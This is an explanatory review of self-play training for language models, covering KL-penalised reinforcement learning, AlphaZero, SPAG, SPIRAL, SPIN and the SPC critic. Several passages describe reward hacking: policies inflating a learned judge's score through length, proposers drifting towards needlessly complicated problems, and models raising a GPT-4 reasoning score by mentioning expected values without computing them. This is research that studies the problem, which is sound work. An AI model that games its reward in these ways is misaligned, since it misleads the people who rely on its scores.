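# Self-play for language models: earlier methods, their limits, and the hacking of learned reward models

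## What self-play is and where its reward comes from

Self-play is a family of training methods in which a machine-learning system gets its opponents, tasks or judgements from itself or copies of itself. It began with board games, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program in the 1990s. Since 2024 researchers have applied self-play to large language models.

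Language models learn mostly from text and worked examples written by people, and Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that good sources are running out. A model that makes its own exercises needs fewer written by people. It still needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, and self-play methods differ mainly in where they get that signal.

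### Training a language model on a reward

Most self-play for language models uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In each round, the model receives a prompt and writes several answers, drawing each at random according to its own probabilities. Something outside the training step gives each answer a score, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. The model in training is called the policy because it is treated here as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

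Language models are a simpler setting than the one researchers built reinforcement learning for. A robot, for example, takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model usually gets one prompt, writes one answer and receives one score for the whole answer.

Let x be the prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer. For each sampled answer, training adjusts the weights in the direction that increases π(y | x), in proportion to r(x, y). Implementations commonly subtract the average score first, so that below-average answers become less likely. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the adjustments cancel and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert reports that many training recipes therefore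 keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A self-play system that invents its own problems has to produce ones in that range without anyone filtering them.

Trainers seldom let the policy chase the reward freely. If they did, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the policy might exploit errors in the reward. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. The policy then maximises

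average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL term is the average, over answers the policy itself writes, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was in the reference has a log-ratio of about 2.3. The trainer chooses β, and with it how much such drift costs.

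The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and receive rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy produces the first about 2.7 times as often as the second when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. Choosing a smaller β therefore amounts to trusting the reward more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds the statistical argument that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be meaningful.

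The penalty does not correct a bad reward, though. Under the formula, the policy still shifts towards whatever scores well, including outputs the reward overrates, and a larger β only makes the shift smaller. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most training on human preferences uses the penalty, but many recipes for reasoning models, whose reward comes from checking answers, have dropped it. Their builders thought this reward was less open to exploitation and wanted the policy to explore further.

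### How a reward goes wrong

Human feedback is slow and expensive, so trainers often replace it with a learned reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of a human or an exact check. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The broader term "judge" covers any model whose evaluation of an answer serves as the reward, including an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers.

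Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia. One answer is "Canberra". Another spends three paragraphs on Australian history and concludes that the capital is Sydney. A judge that learned from people who mostly liked more detailed answers might give the first 0.5 and the second 0.8. Training on those scores then makes long answers more likely. Over many rounds, the measured reward rises and the answers get longer, while their accuracy stays flat or falls. Raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to cheat, whenever training optimises a score that differs from the goal.

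Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between the true objective and its stand-in as r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y). On their account, the two agree well enough early in training, when a high score usually goes with a good answer. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs. A judge's average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

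The length example is realistic. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 50 cases selected for length bias. GPT-5.1 picked the right answer in 62 percent of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 30 percent, where chance would give 50. Two models built specifically to supply rewards scored 58 and 42 percent. A written rubric raised GPT-5.1 to 78 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 68. The sample is small and was chosen to be difficult, so these figures are weak evidence about everyday grading. But they are relevant here because training against a judge tends to steer a policy towards such difficult cases.

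The alternative to a judge is a verifier, a procedure outside the model that decides whether an answer is correct. It might compare the answer with a stored key, run a program against tests or pass a proof to a proof checker. A verifiable reward is one that a verifier computes. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise distinguishes answer checkers, rules and executable tests from learned reward models. In the Australian example, a verifier might check whether the final answer is "Canberra" and give 1 to the short reply and 0 to the long one, with no reward for length.

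Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound and call all others judges. Common usage is looser. Researchers call a test suite's output a verifiable reward even though the suite can pass a program that fails on an untested input. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate property that a verifier may or may not have. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer to the task as stated. If the task asks only for a final answer, a sound verifier can still give full marks to a lucky guess at the end of a nonsensical argument. Wang and colleagues count this among the ways in which verifiable rewards, too, fall short of what people want.

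### Two players, or a proposer and a solver

In symmetric self-play, two copies of a system play a game against each other under the same rules. An everyday example is a person playing chess alone and turning the board round after every move. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent is always about the right strength because it improves along with the player.

In asymmetric self-play, a proposer invents tasks and a solver attempts them. Tasks that are too easy or impossible teach the solver nothing. Papers also call the proposer a challenger or a conjecturer, and often one model plays both roles. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a special prompt turns the model into the challenger, which aims to minimise the reward that the solver maximises. Taken literally, that aim favours impossible questions, so the proposer's reward needs to be designed with some care.

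Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trace the idea to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003 and 2011, which they summarise as one agent inventing questions for another to answer. Schmidhuber's earlier system was closer to a symmetric game built on self-made tasks. It had two evenly matched modules, and either could suggest an experiment and predict its result. If they disagreed, they could bet, and the system ran the experiment and moved reward from the loser to the winner. Each module gained by finding experiments whose outcome it could predict and the other could not, so once both could predict a result, there was nothing left to bet on.

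*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) dropped the second player. A single search goes through pairs, each made of a new task and a change to the current solver. It accepts the first pair for which the old solver fails the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything learned before. Because the search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, it keeps adding the simplest thing the solver cannot yet do. Every task includes a fixed procedure for deciding whether it has been solved, which would now be called a verifier.

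The name comes from Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, who split one agent into two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice moves about a simulated world, changes things and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, if the world resets, repeat it. With t_A and t_B for the time each takes and γ for a scaling constant, the rewards are

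R_B = −γ · t_B  and  R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob earns more by finishing faster, and Alice earns more the further Bob's time exceeds Alice's. Suppose an episode lasts at most 30 steps and γ is 1. When Bob fails, the rules set t_B to the time Alice left over. A five-step task that Bob fails then earns Alice 25 − 5 = 20, while a twelve-step task that Bob fails earns only 18 − 12 = 6. If Bob matches Alice's time, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by choosing the simplest task that Bob cannot do, and that task gets harder as Bob improves.

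In a toy corridor of 25 positions, this produced a workable curriculum. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later hindered training, because Bob never had to make a long trip. The trained Alice began with short trips and lengthened them, and Bob did as well as with a standard method that gives extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places.

Alice sets a task by performing it, so in a world that resets, the task is certainly possible, and the state of the world shows whether Bob has succeeded. But the method works only where the world can be reset or its changes more or less undone. A language model can write "prove the following" or "what does this program print?" without doing the task itself, so the question may have no answer, or the model may have the wrong one in mind. Asymmetric self-play in language therefore needs another way to tell whether a task is any good and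 whether an attempt at it succeeded.

The usual way to control the quality of tasks is to base the proposer's reward on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. *SPADE* (2026) describes one such system, in which the proposer earns its reward for problems that the solver solves on some attempts but not all, since those are the problems the solver can learn from. Like other measured rewards, this one can be inflated by the policy it trains. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens over long runs, as proposers drift towards needlessly complicated problems that do not help the solver.

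### The complaint against earlier self-play

Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system that runs programs to vet proposed tasks and check answers. They wrote that earlier self-play suffered from narrow domains, fixed functionalities, or "learned reward models that are prone to hacking". They cited three works together for this claim: AlphaZero, which learned Go through self-play; SPC, which trains a critic of other models' reasoning; and SPIN, which trains a model to tell its own answers from human ones.

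It is unclear from the sentence which criticism applies to which work. The citations are in the same order as the criticisms, but that is weak evidence that they correspond, and the third criticism cannot apply to AlphaZero, since the rules of Go decide who has won. That criticism better fits some methods that Zhao and colleagues discuss near the end of their paper. These include Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model grades its own answers, and a system called eva, whose reward model they describe as the main bottleneck because such models are unreliable on reasoning tasks.

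The three criticisms have different remedies, so it makes sense to consider them separately. A verifier addresses the hacking of reward models at least partly, though Zhao and colleagues say only that feedback from a real environment "helps prevent" it. A verifier does not obviously reduce narrowness and may make it worse. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies by subject and found them concentrated in domains where answers can be checked, with few studies of open-ended work such as creative writing.

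The reward in self-play can come from five sources, each with its own advantage. The rules of a game are exact and easy to apply, and the opponent becomes harder to beat without human help. Human-written answers let the reward compare the model's answers with work that people actually produced. A model's judgement can be applied to anything that can be put into words; some methods use a cruder form of it, the agreement reward, which rewards the model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts give. Running a program produces a result that fluent prose cannot change. A proof checker is stricter still, because it tests every step of an argument.

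Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, rank such signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the self-improvement demonstrated so far is stronger when the signal ranks higher, which favours programs and proof checkers. But they concede that the ranking leaves out the prior problem of choosing what deserves evaluation, and a defender of learned judges can fairly reply that much of what people want from a language model is something no checker can assess.

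The disagreement is over three questions. Can a learned judge remain reliable while a policy trains against it round after round, or does every such judge eventually fail? Is an accurate verifier sufficient, given that a proposer may fill the training with tasks that are checkable but not worth doing? And can self-play work outside the domains where answers can be checked, either by transferring skills from those domains or by finding a reward that remains reliable elsewhere?

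## Games whose rules decide the winner

Games give self-play an exact reward, with no judge to persuade, and an opponent that improves as the player does. A computer can also play and score millions of games without human labels. It is less clear how much of the skill a model acquires this way is useful outside the game.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

Samuel's checkers program scored a position by adding up hand-picked features, such as the difference in pieces, each with its own weight. It adjusted the weights to bring a position's score closer to the score it found by looking several moves ahead. In one arrangement, a version that kept adjusting its weights played against a frozen version, and the frozen version copied its opponent's weights after losing. Tesauro's TD-Gammon replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning. After each move, training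 shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon about as well as strong human players, although its best versions also used some hand-designed features.

AlphaZero needed no such features. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random play, knowing only the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for every move, p, and a value between −1 and 1, v, which estimates the final result. Training repeats three steps:

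1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The number of simulations that pass through each move determines a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The program picks moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
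3. **Train.** An optimiser adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term pulls the predicted result v towards the actual result z. The π · log p term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and the last term keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 and values the position at 0.2. The search then spends 60 percent of its simulations on that move, and the player goes on to win. Training raises the move's probability towards 0.6 and the position's value towards 1. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to match the search therefore tends to improve it, and the next search starts from the improved network.

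AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40.

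The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program that was both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered chess had learned nothing about Go.

### A word game with a simple rule

This method is hard to apply to language. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the vast number of possible actions and to most checks on language being weaker than the rules of a board game. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a language model's next move can be any paragraph. One way around the weak checks is to use a game in which the players talk freely but a simple rule decides who wins.

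*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents SPAG, a method that uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but must not use it. The defender has one guess at the word, announced in a set phrase, and wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after a set number of turns, the game is a tie. A short program decides the result by searching the conversation for the secret word, its plural and its common verb endings, so no model has to judge the players.

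In one game printed in the paper, the word was "momentum". The attacker began by asking what came to mind about physics, and the defender listed gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then described a ball moving at constant speed and asked what property kept it going in the same direction. The defender lost by replying that it was the ball's momentum.

The attacker's total reward for a win is 1 and the defender's is −1, spread over the turns. Each turn counts for γ = 0.8 times as much as the next, since later turns have more to do with the outcome. In a game of T turns that the attacker wins, its reward for turn t is

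r_t = (1 − γ) · γ^(T−t) / (1 − γ^T)

The "momentum" game had two turns, so the question about physics earns 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, and the question about the ball earns 0.20/0.36, or about 0.56. (The paper prints T + 1 instead of T in the denominator, but the two rewards would then add up to 0.74 instead of the 1 it specifies.) The defender's answers receive −0.44 and −0.56, but training never uses these negative scores. Cheng and colleagues found that penalties could destabilise training, so they trained each role only on games it had won. The model therefore learns from this game to ask such questions, but not to avoid such answers.

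The rule is exact but very literal. In another printed game, the word was "vaccine" and the defender said "vaccination" in its first answer. The program evidently did not count this as saying the word, and the defender later won by guessing "vaccine".

The open models in the study, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, could not follow the rules reliably, so they first learned to imitate the winners of 30,000 games that GPT-4 had played against itself, each with a different common word. Then, in each of three rounds, each model played both roles in games using a list of 50,000 words and trained on the winning side's turns. A KL penalty limited how much the model changed in each round, and the researchers mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve its general abilities. SPAG needs no human to judge the games, but it relies on GPT-4's play and on examples written by GPT-3.

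The reported gains are modest. LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. Baichuan-2-13B's rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then 56.8. A fairer baseline is the imitation model given more ordinary training instead of self-play. This baseline scored 51.2 for LLaMA-2-7B and 55.8 for Baichuan-2-13B. Self-play beat it by 0.5 and 0.3 points after one round and by 1.4 and 1.0 after three.

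The choice of game also mattered. Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with two guessing games that have no adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. LLaMA-2-7B ended at 47.8 and 48.8, slightly below its starting score. The researchers suspect that the city game covers too few topics, which would support the criticism of narrowness. Unlike these games, Taboo has an opponent and covers a large vocabulary, so it is hard to tell which difference helped.

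### SPIRAL and the transfer to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer much stronger evidence. They trained models on three small games: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player gets one card and can bet, call or fold without seeing the other's; and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade goods that they value differently. One model plays both sides and trains on the games as it goes, receiving a reward of 1, 0 or −1 only at the end of each game. The training has no imitation stage and includes no mathematics problems.

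Using one model for both sides creates a difficulty, because the sides are not equal. The player who starts at tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so part of its reward reflects luck in the seating. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of results, b, for each game G and each role p, and trains on the difference from that average:

b(G, p) ← 0.95 · b(G, p) + 0.05 · R,  A = R − b(G, p)

Here R is the result of the latest game and A is how much training strengthens or weakens the moves. Suppose the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts for 0.6 when the model moved first and 1.4 when it moved second. Without separate averages for the two players, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves. Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent at around step 150.

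Six of the study's eight benchmarks test mathematics, one tests graduate-level science, and one tests broad knowledge. The averages for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, were as follows.

| Training | Average score, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
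| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics problems, then self-play on games | 47.9 |

Several controls support this result. Imitating about twice as many games brought no further improvement, so the advantage of self-play does not come only from more data. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning score ended slightly below where it began. Learning to win was therefore not enough, and an opponent that kept improving seems to have been essential. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same average. Training on three simple games came within 1.5 points of training on mathematics.

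The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, though. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points and Octothinker-8B-Base 8.0, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0, even though it started at 23.9 and had room to improve. Part of the base models' gain plausibly comes from learning to work through a problem and state a final answer, which instruction-tuned models already do. The runs against fixed opponents are some evidence against this, because they should have taught the same habits. It would still be unwise to expect a ten-point gain from a model that has already had extensive training.

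To show which reasoning patterns transfer, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 look for them in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. In samples from late in training, GPT-4.1 found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. It found explicit calculation of expected values in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions. These figures are consistent with the model carrying general habits from one domain to the other, but they are weaker evidence of transfer than the benchmark scores. Similar frequencies do not show that one caused the other, and the prompts told GPT-4.1 to look for transfer.

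### Three versions of the charge of narrowness

Zhao and colleagues criticized earlier self-play for its narrow domains. They may have meant that a game exercises only a few skills, that winning rewards tricks that are useless elsewhere, or that most language tasks have no winner. The reported transfer addresses some of these objections much better than others.

The objection that games exercise few skills is right about AlphaZero's networks and partly right about SPIRAL's. A model trained only on poker won 91.7 percent of its games of Pig Dice, a game of risk it had not trained on, against models trained on the other two games. A model trained only on negotiation won 1.1 percent. On the reasoning benchmarks, however, the number of training games made little difference. The model trained on poker alone scored 43.4, compared with 44.5 for all three games and 41.3 for poker with tic-tac-toe.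 Poker with only three cards therefore produced most of the benefit, which suggests that transfer does not depend mainly on covering many skills.

Training on a broader set of games seems to help with a broader set of puzzles. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. They used ordinary reinforcement learning without self-play, so the result bears on games as training material, not on the value of an improving opponent. On 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning tasks, the model's score rose from 56.0 to 63.5 percent, compared with 62.3 percent after training on mathematics and 59.0 percent after training on code.

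The lead over mathematics is small but statistically clear, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. However, the comparison may favour games, because the mathematics run used only 100 problems, with about a thousand attempts at each, whereas a game can keep producing new positions. Reasoning Gym also includes games among its tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found inconclusive changes on harder tests of competition mathematics and software engineering.

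In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) develop the objection that self-play can teach tricks that are useless outside the game. A player may win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. Only the second habit helps in mathematics, but a reward for winning strengthens both equally. The team also reran SPIRAL from its published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. Averaging their figures for the same eight benchmarks gives a rise from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original gain, and about half of that rise comes from a single mathematics test. One competition score did not change, and another fell from 50 to 45 percent.

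The rerun by Feng and colleagues weakens the case for SPIRAL but does not refute it. They report about 30 GPU-hours per training run, whereas Liu and colleagues used eight faster GPUs for about 25 hours, or 200 GPU-hours. The competition tests also contain very few problems, and Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each, while the scores in the rerun look like those of single attempts. The safest conclusion is that transfer from these games is real but its size is uncertain, even for the same model and code.

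The remedy in *Stratagem* is to score the reasoning as well as the result. With A_game for SPIRAL's usual training signal, the new signal is

A = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

GPT-4 sets φ between 0 and 1 according to how abstract and reusable the reasoning looks, and ψ between −1 and 1 according to whether it deepens over the game. If φ is 0, the reward is only the small second term, whether the model wins or loses. The average over the eight benchmarks rose to 43.3, and the model also did better than the rerun of SPIRAL on three unfamiliar games.

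Using GPT-4's scores in the reward gives up the main advantage of a game, which is that no judge affects the reward. A model can raise its score by mentioning expected values, even if it calculates them incorrectly. Claude and Gemini largely agreed with GPT-4's scores, but the three models could share a bias toward abstract vocabulary. The trained model's improvement on tests with known answers is better evidence that it learned more than vocabulary.

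*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds transfer. It describes a method closer to AlphaZero, in which a language model learns from a search that ranks possible moves by value. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on games it had not trained on rose from 15 to 45 percent, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The benefit varied between models, and longer reasoning alone did not produce it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which covers training on mathematics and code, reports that researchers still debate transfer beyond the training domain.

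The objection remains that most language tasks have no winner. Yu and colleagues point out that open-ended work poses a problem even before grading, because without a measure of success a system cannot identify which tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. Skills learned in games may carry over to tasks without a winner, but the benchmarks behind the reported gains consist of problems with known answers, such as mathematics, multiple-choice questions and generated puzzles. The studies do not test whether learning to play poker helps a model write better letters or give better advice.

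## Imitating human answers and training for one fixed role

Writing a letter or giving advice has no winner, but people have written many good examples of both. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns such examples into a game with a definite result, where the task is to tell the example answer from the model's answer to the same prompt. Chen, Deng and colleagues designed SPIN for models that no longer benefit from ordinary training on the same examples (*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, 2024).

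### How SPIN works

Ordinary fine-tuning makes each example answer more likely. After a pass or two through the data it stops helping, although the model's own answers are often still recognisably worse than the examples. SPIN trains on that remaining difference, in rounds of three steps:

1. The current model writes its own answer y′ to each prompt x in a dataset that already contains an example answer y.
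2. A copy of the model trains to score y above y′.
3. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the next round begins with fresh answers from it.

One player tries to spot the model's answers, and the other tries to write answers that pass for human examples. This would normally take two networks, a scorer and a writer. SPIN needs only one because it uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If p_t is the old model and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best writer for a score f is proportional to p_t · exp(f/λ). Rearranging the formula shows that any new model p_θ is the best writer for the score f = λ · log(p_θ/p_t). Training can therefore adjust the writer directly and compute the score from the two models' probabilities.

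The loss is

L(θ) = average of ℓ( λ · log[p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − λ · log[p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)] )

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and p_t(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen model from the previous round. The constant λ sets how much a change in probability counts. The function ℓ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)) is small when s is large and positive. The average is over the prompts, their example answers and the old model's answers.

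At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the example answer ten times as likely and the model's own answer a tenth as likely. With λ = 0.1, the difference in scores is 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49.

If both answers became ten times as likely, the loss would stay at 0.69, because it depends only on the gap. The loss can even fall while the example answer becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the model's own answer falls further. This could be one form of the misalignment between training and generation that *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) lists as one of SPIN's two major limitations.

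### Where the training stops

Let p_data be the distribution of the example answers, and assume that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that if the current model already matches p_data, no change to the weights can lower the loss, whatever the value of λ. They also prove that if the model does not match p_data, some change to the weights can lower the loss for at least one value of λ.

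The first half follows from symmetry. When the model writes exactly as the examples do, any pair of answers is equally likely in either order. A change that gives a score difference of s in one order gives −s in the other. Since ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) is never below ℓ(0). With s = 1, for instance, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81, above ℓ(0) = 0.69. The proof of the second half uses a switch from the current model to p_data. As λ rises from 0, the loss after the switch initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the two KL divergences between the distributions, which is positive unless they are identical.

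A second theorem gives the exact minimum of each round's loss, provided the model can represent it:

p_{t+1} ∝ p_t · (p_data / p_t)^(1/λ)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The examples give the first answer 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, while the current model gives each half the time. With λ = 1, the next model matches the examples. With λ = 2, it moves part of the way and gives the first answer 67 percent of the time. The experiments used λ = 0.1 in every round except the last. At that value, the formula puts the odds of the first answer at about a million to one, far above the target of four to one, and the next round would overshoot by more in the other direction. In this two-answer case, if every round is solved exactly, the model converges to the target only if λ is above one half.

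Actual training takes small steps and presumably stops well short of the minimum, which would explain why the experiments did not behave like this. The theorem identifies a point where training would settle, but does not guarantee that training reaches it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a form of convergence for methods of this kind, but only for the average over all rounds and with a bounded reward. In practice people use the model from the last round, and SPIN's implicit reward is unbounded.

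### What SPIN gains and what limits it

Chen, Deng and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set and ran four rounds of training. From the second round on, they also reused the model's answers from the previous round. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the scores on three of them: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and MMLU (broad knowledge).

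| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| One more pass of ordinary fine-tuning | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the total gain, while the MMLU score fell slightly. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds.

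The gains shrink from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth, as expected of a method with a fixed target. Chen, Deng and colleagues accept that the target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the examples, it can learn nothing more from the game. Even before then, if the model writes a correct solution and the example contains a mistake, the loss still favours the example.

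OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues used as targets in this experiment, so the Mistral model was learning to imitate another chatbot rather than people. The theorem does not depend on who wrote the examples, but the experiment provides little evidence of how close SPIN can bring a model to skilled human writing.

SPIN can get more out of data a developer already has. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.9 points, while the first round of SPIN raised it by 2.7. Chen, Deng and colleagues also compared SPIN with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. A DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 averaged 61.3. SPIN passed this in its second round without any new labels. Preference labels still helped, since training the final SPIN model on the same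 pairs raised its average from 63.2 to 64.1.

Later results are less favourable. Li and colleagues compared SPIN with ordinary fine-tuning, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. After three rounds, SPIN's average score across four benchmarks was 0.1 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's on Qwen3-4B, 0.2 higher on Mistral-7B and 0.1 higher on Qwen3-14B. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the four benchmarks exclude GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where the original gains were concentrated. They suggest that the benefit is narrower than a six-benchmark average implies.

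SPIN is also unstable. When the generated answer to a prompt matches the real one, their scores cancel for every setting of the weights, so the loss is constant and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *SPACE* (2025) avoids this by training on real and generated answers separately. Li and colleagues give the two kinds of answer fixed target scores, one positive and one negative, and penalise the squared distance from them. In their runs, the size of SPIN's weight updates, before scaling, started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while those of their own method stayed between 10 and 100. Their method beat SPIN by 0.7 to 1.9 points after three rounds. Both methods make training smoother but still train the model to match the example answers.

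### A critic trained on planted errors

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. Comparing a final answer with a key is easy, but identifying the step that went wrong is much harder, and human labels for individual steps are expensive. *SPC* generates the mistakes instead. A "sneaky generator" takes a correct step from a partial solution, picks one of five common types of error and rewrites the step to contain it. A critic then reads the solution up to that point and writes a short analysis with a verdict.

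To confirm that the planted step is harmful, the researchers have another language model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75 percent of the time and the altered step never does. This test uses known final answers instead of step labels. Because it measures whether a step prevents a right answer rather than whether the step is false, it can miss an error that the model sometimes recovers from, and it could count a true but unhelpful step as wrong.

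For each valid planted error, the rewards are

- critic +1 and generator −1 if the critic finds it;
- critic −1 and generator +1 if the critic misses it.

The generator also receives −1 for a step that fails the validity test. Without this penalty, 12.1 percent of its steps derailed the solver. With it, the share rose from 21.5 to 33.6 percent over two rounds of training. The critic also sees genuine correct steps, so it cannot win by calling every step wrong.

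Both players start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rely on human labels for their initial training. The generator imitates pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, with GPT-4 writing out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. The critic imitates about 21,800 critiques that agree with the human labels. After this initial training, SPC needs no more step labels.

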